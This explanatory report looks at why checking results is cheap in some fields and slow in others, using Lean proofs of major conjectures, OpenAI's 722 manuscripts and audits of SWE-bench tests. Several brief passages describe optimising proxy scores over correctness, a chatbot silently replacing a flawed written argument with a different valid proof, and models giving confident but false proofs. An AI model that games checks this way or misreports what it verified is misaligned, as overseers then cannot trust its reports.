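# The uneven cost of checking scientific results, and where unchecked results accumulate

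## What it costs to check a result, and how a backlog forms

Scientific fields differ widely in what it takes to check whether a new result is true. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof step by step if someone has written it in a language made for that purpose. A materials scientist who predicts a new crystal has to make the crystal and measure it. A company with a promising drug has to give it to patients and follow them, often for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made all three kinds of claims easier to produce, while checking them has become much easier in some fields and hardly any easier in others. Where scientists announce results faster than anyone can decisively check them, the unchecked results form a backlog.

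Checking a result takes much longer in some fields than in others. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of the company's AI agents took about 88 hours to find its solution to a 90-year-old question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and running the verification took another 17 hours. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that software now predicts new crystal structures by the million, but confirming them takes heavy computation, then synthesis and measurement in a laboratory. They write that a new drug can need a decade of staged testing, and cite a 2016 estimate of $2.6 billion to bring one to market. That sum covers the whole process from laboratory research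 to sale, so it overstates the cost of the trials alone.

### Kinds of check

A check is any procedure that gives independent grounds for accepting or rejecting a claim. For example, a second laboratory can check a prediction about a crystal by growing the crystal and measuring its structure.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes two common kinds of check by the data they use. A reproduction runs the original analysis again on the original data, as when an economist reruns a colleague's code on the colleague's spreadsheet to see whether it produces the same table. A replication repeats the study with new data or new material, as when a second hospital gives the same treatment to new patients. A reproduction can catch a coding error but cannot reveal that the original sample was unusual by chance.

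A proxy check is an easier measure that stands in for the decisive check. Chemists compute a crystal's energy before anyone tries to make it, and programmers run a suite of tests rather than watch a program in use for years. Automated research relies heavily on proxy checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reports that one language model often judges another when these systems review and revise their own work. Of the nine systems at level L4 of the survey's scale, only one reached an outside check at the review and revision stage.

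A required check is one that a rule says must be done before anyone may use a result, such as the trials a regulator requires before a company can sell a drug. The rule determines who waits, though it doesn't reduce the work of checking. Patients have to wait for the trial to finish, but no such rule stops a mathematician from citing an unverified lemma on the day it appears.

### The components of checking cost

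Checking cost is the time, money and expert labour that one decisive check takes. How many checks a field can run at once and how clear an answer each one gives matter just as much.

Extra effort does not remove the waiting time involved in checking a result. A plant breeder who wants to know whether a crop withstands drought has to wait one or more growing seasons, and a trial of a treatment for a chronic disease has to follow patients for years. Tomašev and colleagues write that AI agents cannot accelerate biological time.

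Monetary costs change more easily, but they do not always fall. The cost of sequencing a human genome has dropped by several orders of magnitude. The cost of developing a drug, adjusted for inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years, according to a 2012 estimate. Pharmaceutical researchers call this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the long run of improvement in computer chips.

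Expert time is often the hardest resource to obtain for checking a result. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, lists what a reader has to do to judge whether a paper's claims hold: find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, confirm that the evidence supports what the author says it supports, and keep track of the limitations. A paper's author organises the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it from the prose.

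Formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, changes this by moving the labour from checking a proof to writing it. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a work-week, and the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites them to show how tedious the work was until very recently. Once a formal proof exists, repeating the check takes almost no work. Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) reported that a fast workstation processed all of Mathlib, the community's main library of formal mathematics, in 20 to 28 minutes. Someone who knows the field still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

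Fields also differ in how many checks they can run at once. People can run a proof checker on as many computers as they want, while particle physicists who need the highest energies share one Large Hadron Collider. Clinical trials draw on a limited supply of volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that more personalised treatments could divide that supply into smaller groups, making each trial take longer to fill. A field's checking capacity, the number of decisive checks it can carry out in a year, depends on shared resources like these as well as on the time and money each check takes.

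Then there is noise. A proof checker accepts or rejects. A replication often does neither: the National Academies caution that the outcome may be only a degree of agreement between two studies, and that a failed replication calls for more work to find out whether the original was wrong or the two studies differed in some way nobody had noticed. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, fold noise into cost with a simple ratio. If a check costs c and its decisiveness is κ, a number above 0 and up to 1, the effective cost is

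C_eff = c / κ

On a natural reading of the ratio, a $1 million experiment that settles the question half the time costs $2 million per settled question. The ratio also explains how a computer simulation can be cheap to run but expensive per settled question, since κ is small when the simulator leaves out the mechanism that matters. If anything, the ratio understates the cost of relying on simulations, because a simulation with the wrong physics gives the same wrong answer every time, so repeating it doesn't reduce the error the way repeating a noisy experiment averages out the noise.

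### Verifier's law

AI researchers have drawn up a similar list, but to predict what AI systems will become good at. In much current training, the system attempts a task many times, and an automatic score determines which attempts the training reinforces, so tasks that are easy to score are easy to train on. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

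Wei names five conditions that make verification easy: people agree on what a good solution is, verifying one takes seconds, many can be verified at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions rather than just passing or failing them. The second, third and fourth conditions correspond directly to waiting time, parallel capacity and noise. Money and expert hours are not on the list, presumably because a check that a computer finishes in seconds uses little of either. Any check requires agreement on what counts as success. The graded score matters for training, but a scientist can do without it; a mathematician checking a proof, for example, wants a plain yes or no.

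The evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because few popular benchmarks could have shown AI failing on tasks that don't meet Wei's first four conditions. As Wei observes, a benchmark that doesn't meet them would have trouble becoming popular.

If the law holds, AI output should grow fastest in the fields best able to check it, and backlogs should stay small. But backlogs can still form when the check is only a proxy. A developer can train a system against a computed energy or another quick score that meets Wei's conditions, and the system will then produce many candidates whose decisive check still requires a laboratory or a clinic. Some claims take much longer to check than to make even without AI. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes one sentence to propose and years to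 verify.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose researchers in a field announce R results a year and can check B of them. While R exceeds B, the backlog grows by R − B a year. If they announce 300 results a year, can check 100, and start with no backlog, then after five years they have announced 1,500 results and checked 500, leaving 1,000 unchecked. If they check these in order of arrival, the last one waits ten years.

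Each further year at these rates adds 200 results to the queue and two years to the wait. If the surge ends and arrivals drop back to 100 a year, the queue stays at 1,000 and a new result still waits ten years. If arrivals stay at 300 a year and capacity triples to match, the wait falls to three years and four months, but the queue shrinks only once capacity exceeds arrivals.

You and colleagues, whose subject is peer review, express the imbalance as a ratio that they call verification pressure:

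Λ = R × C_eff / B_eff

Here B_eff is the checking effort that a community can supply in a year, in the same units as the effective cost of one check. Dividing B_eff by C_eff gives the number of checks, B, so Λ is simply R divided by B. The probability that a given result receives a check is then

q = min(1, 1/Λ)

When Λ is 1 or less, the community can check everything. In the example, Λ is 3 and q is one third, which matches the 500 checks for 1,500 results. Ma describes the same limit, saying that filtering works only while the cost of verifying one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the community's capacity.

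The formula for q assumes random service, meaning that checkers pick results from the pile regardless of content. You et al. concede that real committees direct their attention strategically. A claimed solution to a famous problem attracts experts quickly, while a routine result may never attract any. An average chance of one in three can therefore include some results that are almost certain to be checked and others that have almost no chance. The formula also leaves out the ranking of candidates before testing, which lets a field use its 100 checks on the most promising 100. Nor does it track whether unchecked results stay in the pile. A conference must accept or reject each paper by a deadline, so an unchecked paper leaves the pile with a proxy judgement attached, whereas an untested crystal can sit in a database indefinitely.

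How much a field loses by relying on proxy judgements depends on how good they are. You and colleagues measure the loss by ρ, the correlation between the scores that papers receive and their true value:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

The term r is the variance of the proxy's errors divided by the variance in true value among papers. With q at one third and r at 1, ρ is about 0.83. However, the formula contains a slip, because it treats every score as a blend of checked and unchecked judgement, while You and colleagues describe a process in which each paper is either checked or not. The squared term should therefore be a plain 1 − q, which lowers ρ to about 0.77. Their qualitative conclusion still holds: scores drift away from the truth as checks become rarer and proxies worse. Rare checks also change what authors do, because an hour spent polishing a benchmark score starts to benefit them more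 than an hour spent making sure the result is right. All of this is still theory, as You and colleagues outline how one might measure these quantities in real conferences but have not done it.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) makes a much more dramatic projection about the "verification gap", which it defines as the distance between scientific output and the ability to verify it. The paper starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. Assuming that human checking capacity stays constant, it concludes that the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The arithmetic is correct, since five years contain between 8 and 15 such doublings. But task length does not measure the number of results, and an agent that can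 work ten times as long on one problem does not necessarily produce ten times as many claims. Constant capacity is also a doubtful assumption for any field in which computers do the checking.

### Provisional results and results that others build on

It is hard to judge the harm a backlog does from its size without knowing who is using the results in it. Verification debt is the checking that someone still has to do before anyone can rely on a result. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) in *Managing Verification Debt*, it begins to accumulate when a researcher carries the unchecked result into a later claim or decision, for instance by designing an experiment around it. Each further step makes an error more damaging and the original basis harder to reconstruct. Delay alone creates no debt in their account, and a speculative idea can stay unverified without doing damage as long as everyone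 can see that it is speculative.

Of the 1,000 results in the example, suppose that 950 sit in a database marked as predictions and 50 have become premises in other people's work. The 950 are at worst a missed opportunity, since some are probably true and useful but nobody knows which. The other 50 are a liability, and so is all the work that relies on them.

Labels can help keep the two groups apart. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a "claim ladder" on which authors would place each result: computational candidate, support in the test tube, independent replication, causal mechanism, and claim about practical use. But a label protects only those who read it and act on it, and a reader can change their diet the same day in response to a result about bison and broccoli.

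Celik and Al-Hashimi want something firmer, a "decision gate" at which an accountable person must either confirm that the claims the next stage depends on have passed a check or openly accept the remaining debt. They don't ask for everything to be checked, because that would halt research. They would track the debt by recording the number of unchecked items, their age, their consequences and the depth of the chain of claims that depends on them. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves research. Drug approval is already a legally binding gate of this kind, but most of science has no equivalent.

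Because checking differs between fields, judging AI's effect on backlogs requires a range of cases. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey of automated research, contrasts computational fields, where running code or checking a proof often gives feedback directly, with physical, biological and clinical fields, where feedback is slower and more expensive. Eight cases span that contrast, and the obstacle to checking varies among them. Computers do much of the checking in mathematics and software, although a program can pass its tests and still not work. In materials science and the study of protein structures, computers make predictions in bulk, but the experiments that test them are slow. Checking laboratory biology takes experts hours at the bench. In epidemiology, the data may be public and a reproduction cheap, but the answers are noisy, and a perfect reproduction can repeat a false positive.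 Waiting time and the supply of volunteers limit clinical trials. In drug regulation, the authorities sometimes let patients take a drug before the confirming trial has finished.

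## Mathematics: 722 manuscripts and a proof of 17 million lines

Once someone has written a formal proof, mathematicians can leave most of the checking to a computer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, and more than half of the main results came without a formal proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. The Lean community confirmed it in about a day, while many of OpenAI's much shorter manuscripts still had no comparable check in late November.

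### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Both releases used Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that now develops it. Lean began as a tool for verifying software, and mathematicians adopted it later.

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. The statement is a formula that relies on exact definitions, many of them from the Mathlib library. The proof is usually a series of short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an expression or to argue by induction. Lean expands these commands into a much longer proof in which every logical step is explicit. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts the expanded proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic from what came before. This check also applies to faulty steps caused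 by a bug in a command or an AI system's error, so a user has to trust only the kernel and not the rest of Lean, which is large and complicated.

Every proof also rests on axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness makes two objects equal once a definition has grouped them as equivalent. Choice lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author can add other axioms, and can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will then treat the statement as proved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematical discovery, describes how mathematicians use "sorry" to formalise results that depend on an unproved conjecture. A careless author could also use it to assume what they claim to prove. Lean can list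 every axiom behind a theorem, including any "sorry", so a reader can find such gaps in seconds.

The kernel is itself software and can have bugs, so programmers have written independent versions of it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of these checkers, lists some in C++, Rust, Haskell and C#. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. However, two programmers could misread the same rule in the same way.

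### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel verifies that a proof establishes its statement, but it cannot verify that the statement means what the author intended. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. An author could write it in Lean like this:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

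In words, for every number n there is a number p that is larger than n, is prime, and has p + 2 prime as well. The conjecture is famously difficult. Now suppose the author types an arrow, which means "implies", in place of the first "and":

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

The formula now differs from the conjecture by one symbol and means that for every n there is a p such that, *if* p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. This is trivially true with p = 0, because zero is never larger than a natural number n, and in logic an implication with a false condition is true. The proof takes one line and contains no "sorry", and every correct kernel will accept it, although it doesn't prove the conjecture.

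Mistakes of this kind are harder to notice inside a definition. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025), announced on the Lean community's forum in May 2025, claimed a formal equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes after the announcement, another user pointed to code that González had labelled a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about that function, so a theorem about a placeholder proves nothing about the hypothesis.

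An author can also be open about such a gap. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explores a route to the part of the Navier–Stokes problem that was still open in September. Lean has verified every implication in the paper, but the paper makes clear that its Lean library contains no Navier–Stokes object. The theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and the fluid equations enter only through assumptions from the literature.

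A tool called Comparator helps when the recipient of a proof doesn't trust its author. The recipient writes a challenge file that states the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof, and the author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator checks that the two statements match, that the solution uses only permitted axioms, and that a kernel accepts it. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the recipient must control the challenge file and everything it imports for the verdict to hold, and must not have compiled the author's files beforehand, because hostile code could have altered the challenge. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the challenge file, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

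### The October release

OpenAI's manuscripts came from an internal evaluation in which it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few prominent results, including a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, did not follow the standard procedure.

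International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. It also lists a claimed resolution of the free group factor problem, which mathematicians have worked on since the 1940s. Another manuscript claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

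OpenAI vouched for these results less firmly than for earlier ones. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a much smaller release and said that OpenAI had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. In October, OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

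Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof a few days after the release. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same percentage on 29 November. Either OpenAI had added few formal proofs in seven weeks or Infobae was repeating an older count.

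A family with a formal proof may still contain theorems that Lean has not verified. One family concerns Calderón's problem, which is to determine whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object reveal how well its interior conducts. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof in this family covers a case in which the measurements do not determine the interior's conductivity. The proof does not cover the theorem in the paper's title, which gives conditions under which the measurements do determine it.

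Errors appeared almost immediately. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one mistake. A sign error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Formalizing the first manuscript in Lean would have kept the error from reaching the others, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying which hypotheses and earlier results they rely on.

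Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI credits its own internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. The seventeen affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure includes only problems found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no formal proof. Infobae also reports later corrections to manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions.

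By late November, nobody seems to have independently audited the whole collection. An advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but did not endorse the findings, and outsiders have checked individual results that interested them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and he found only one with a formal proof. That is far below 42%, although the sample is small and covers one field. One possible reason is that number theory relies on a lot of advanced background that nobody had formalised until recently.

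Some mathematicians have gone further and written their own Lean proofs. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* lists about a dozen such efforts. Joris Roos formalised an estimate in harmonic analysis from a plan based on OpenAI's argument, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote a direct proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 11/12. Others have already built on the results. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam extended a bound on the speed of matrix multiplication from complex numbers to other number systems, and Murphy used the zero-free region to prove results about class numbers, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in certain number systems. Murphy's work carries little verification debt because the result he relied on already had a formal proof.

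### Objections and OpenAI's answers

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have given readers a smaller collection in which almost every main result had passed a decisive check. OpenAI responds that it labelled the results as being at different stages of verification, will keep adding formal proofs, and will withdraw manuscripts it cannot repair. Publishing everything at once let outsiders formalise the unverified arguments too, but OpenAI could also have made this possible by releasing those manuscripts separately and later.

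The volume and the writing drew just as much criticism. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. OpenAI has promised clearer exposition and better citations in future releases, as well as money for workshops and conferences.

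Lee also asked a chatbot, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the headline results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the chatbot called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is weak evidence against the result, since a chatbot may flag any surprising claim newer than its training data as doubtful. But it does show that a reader without a formal proof or an expert to ask has no easy way to check the result.

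Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. These would help with checking, because the model's claims of success would deserve more trust if it usually reported having no proof than if it often produced a confident but false one. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the company released statistics on the number of problems attempted. It did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although the advisory group had recommended disclosing prompts and computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland argues that, until others can use the model, people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified. His objection concerns the model's abilities, since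 the number of prompts used doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

Mathematicians have also objected to how AI companies compete for results. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem before OpenAI's announcement in September. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Buckmaster suggested OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies. A proof checker cannot settle this dispute over credit. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners then signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, and the Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

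In late October OpenAI took the opposite approach with another claim, announcing but not publishing a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the framework physicists use for elementary particles, has a sound mathematical foundation. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Withholding the proof spares readers a possibly faulty manuscript but leaves all the checking to the committee.

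### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is closely linked to how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of the function has real part one half, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge says that he began serious work on the problem on 6 October and found the combination of methods that worked on 15 November. Five days later he published a four-page note and the Lean code. The note describes how he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reached the proof, and the code contains the argument.

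In such a case, a new proof risks establishing a subtly different claim. Alpöge didn't have to write the statement himself, because Mathlib already had one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, along with the definition of the zeta function it depends on. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor the number 1, then s has real part one half. The number 1 has to be excluded separately because the ordinary zeta function has no value there, whereas a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

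Having the statement in advance saved a lot of work. People with no stake in Alpöge's proof had written the statement, and others had been able to check it for mistakes. Most of OpenAI's 372 families have no such statement, so someone who knows the specialism has to read each new statement and confirm that it expresses the original problem.

Sutherland published a log of the checks on Alpöge's code. Its main results appear in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026):

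| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines) | Missing or broken code | No errors |
| nanoda, an independent checker | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted the proof in about 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, another independent checker | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted the proof in about 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean, a third independent checker | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Passed every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a computing limit |
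| List of axioms | A hidden assumption | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Comparison of statements | A proof of something else | A match for all five main theorems |

Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This guards against a flawed definition, because a theorem about the wrong function would probably not imply them.

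On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, quoted at length in Mint (2026), declaring "full confidence" in the proof and certifying the theorem's statement as well as the argument. Volunteers had exported the proof to a plain data format before checking it, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Dozens of people had also compiled the code themselves, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A few extra checks were still running on 22 November, including one of the complete export by Lean's official kernel (*Гипотеза Римана*, 2026), but no finished check had found an error.

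The proof could now be wrong only if several independently written programs shared the same flaw, or if the Mathlib definitions contained a mistake that everyone has missed. Both are possible but very unlikely. The certified theorems also cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and which number theorists use constantly. They do not cover broader versions of the conjecture.

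The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis and still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. This required check is mild because it delays only the prize.

### Proofs without formal verification

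OpenAI could in principle quickly clear much of the backlog of October manuscripts that lack a formal proof. Buzzard started a project, funded by a multi-year grant, to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and planned for the time being to assume the mathematics known up to about the 1980s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed the entire project in eleven days and produced about 14 million lines of Lean. Barendregt and Wiedijk's estimate that formalising a textbook page takes a work-week no longer holds when an AI system does the writing.

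The Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours to formalise and verify. At that rate, OpenAI would need 153 days to work through the 216 results one after another, though with enough computers it could handle many at the same time. This estimate is rough, because the results vary in length and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for its work on the Millennium problems, which presumably sped up that work.

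If the share of formalised results did stay at 42% for seven weeks, cost and competing priorities could explain it, but so could errors in some of the proofs. An AI system may be able to repair a flawed argument while formalising it, but it can never finish if the theorem is false. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI tried to formalise a result and failed or never tried. The longer a result stays unformalised while the tools improve, the more reason they have to doubt it.

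### Verified but not understood

Mathematicians can know from a formal proof that a theorem is true without knowing why. Lean had already accepted the formal version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof when the result was announced on 8 September, but in early November mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. According to *The Positive Defect Problem*, the proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid, but leaves open what happens without such a force.

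Part of the difficulty is that the paper and the Lean code contain different proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They gave a chatbot a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The written proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative on the stated range, and returned a valid Lean proof. That Lean proof did not show that the written proof was correct.

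Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The paper and the code also differ in a bound on the effect of pressure and in the argument for that bound. Neither difference shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

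The paper is easier to learn from than the verified proof, which is in code that few people can read comfortably. But the code doesn't verify the paper's own argument, so strictly speaking that argument still belongs in the backlog, even though its conclusion is secure.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare an individual paper with its code, and AI can help. When the researchers asked a chatbot about the estimate with m + 4 derivatives, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes, though they had told it which lemma to look at and had to verify the answer themselves.

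How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want from a theorem. Many papers prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now use those results without the assumption, and without knowing how the proof works, at least where the versions that Alpöge proved are enough. The mathematicians who extended OpenAI's October results also made progress within weeks. Others, though, cared mainly about the method. Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying in March that mathematicians prize problems such as the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Nobody can yet say whether Alpöge's proof contains either.

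Extracting such ideas takes the time of a few experts, and more computers cannot directly replace them. Alpöge admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved and intends to write a proper explanation, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the methods. Buzzard said at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

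Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival proof, a 900-page draft, without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced it hours after Alpöge's release. If it is correct, people may well learn more from it than from 17 million lines of code. But specialists have to check Masullo's draft the traditional way, by reading it line by line, and they were still doing so after Lean users had certified Alpöge's proof.

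## Software: code that passes its tests

Few programs come with a formal proof that they work. Programmers rely mainly on tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare each result with the expected one. A computer can run thousands of tests in minutes, but passing them is only a proxy for correctness, and a test suite can miss serious mistakes. As AI systems write more code, it matters more how good the tests are and whether anyone still reads the code.

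### What tests establish

The following Python function is supposed to return the median of a list of numbers, and its author has written three tests for it:

```
def median(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    return values[len(values) // 2]

assert median([7]) == 7
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([5, 1, 9, 5, 5]) == 5
```

The function sorts the numbers and returns the middle one, and it passes all three tests. But a list with an even number of entries has two middle numbers, and the median is their average. The function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5. The tests can't catch this mistake because they all use lists of odd length.

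A program that passes its tests gives the expected output on the inputs someone chose to test, but it may still fail on other inputs, be open to misuse by an attacker, or be hard for the next programmer to understand and change.

The expected outputs can also be wrong. If the author had believed that the median of a list of even length is the larger of the two middle numbers, they might have added a test that requires the answer 3, and the faulty function would have passed that too. Keles, who blogs about verification and language models, doubts that any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system, because correctness depends partly on what each of them wants from it. A Lean proof can also prove the wrong statement, but a mathematician can usually read that statement in one place, whereas descriptions of a large program's intended behaviour may be scattered over thousands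 of tests, manuals and old emails.

### Two audits of test suites

AI companies use tests to measure how well their models write code, and SWE-bench Verified is one of the most widely used collections. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a fault that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the unfixed code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

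OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and discard the faulty ones. The screening missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out.

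The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole collection, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and a model rarely fails a test that accepts bad code.

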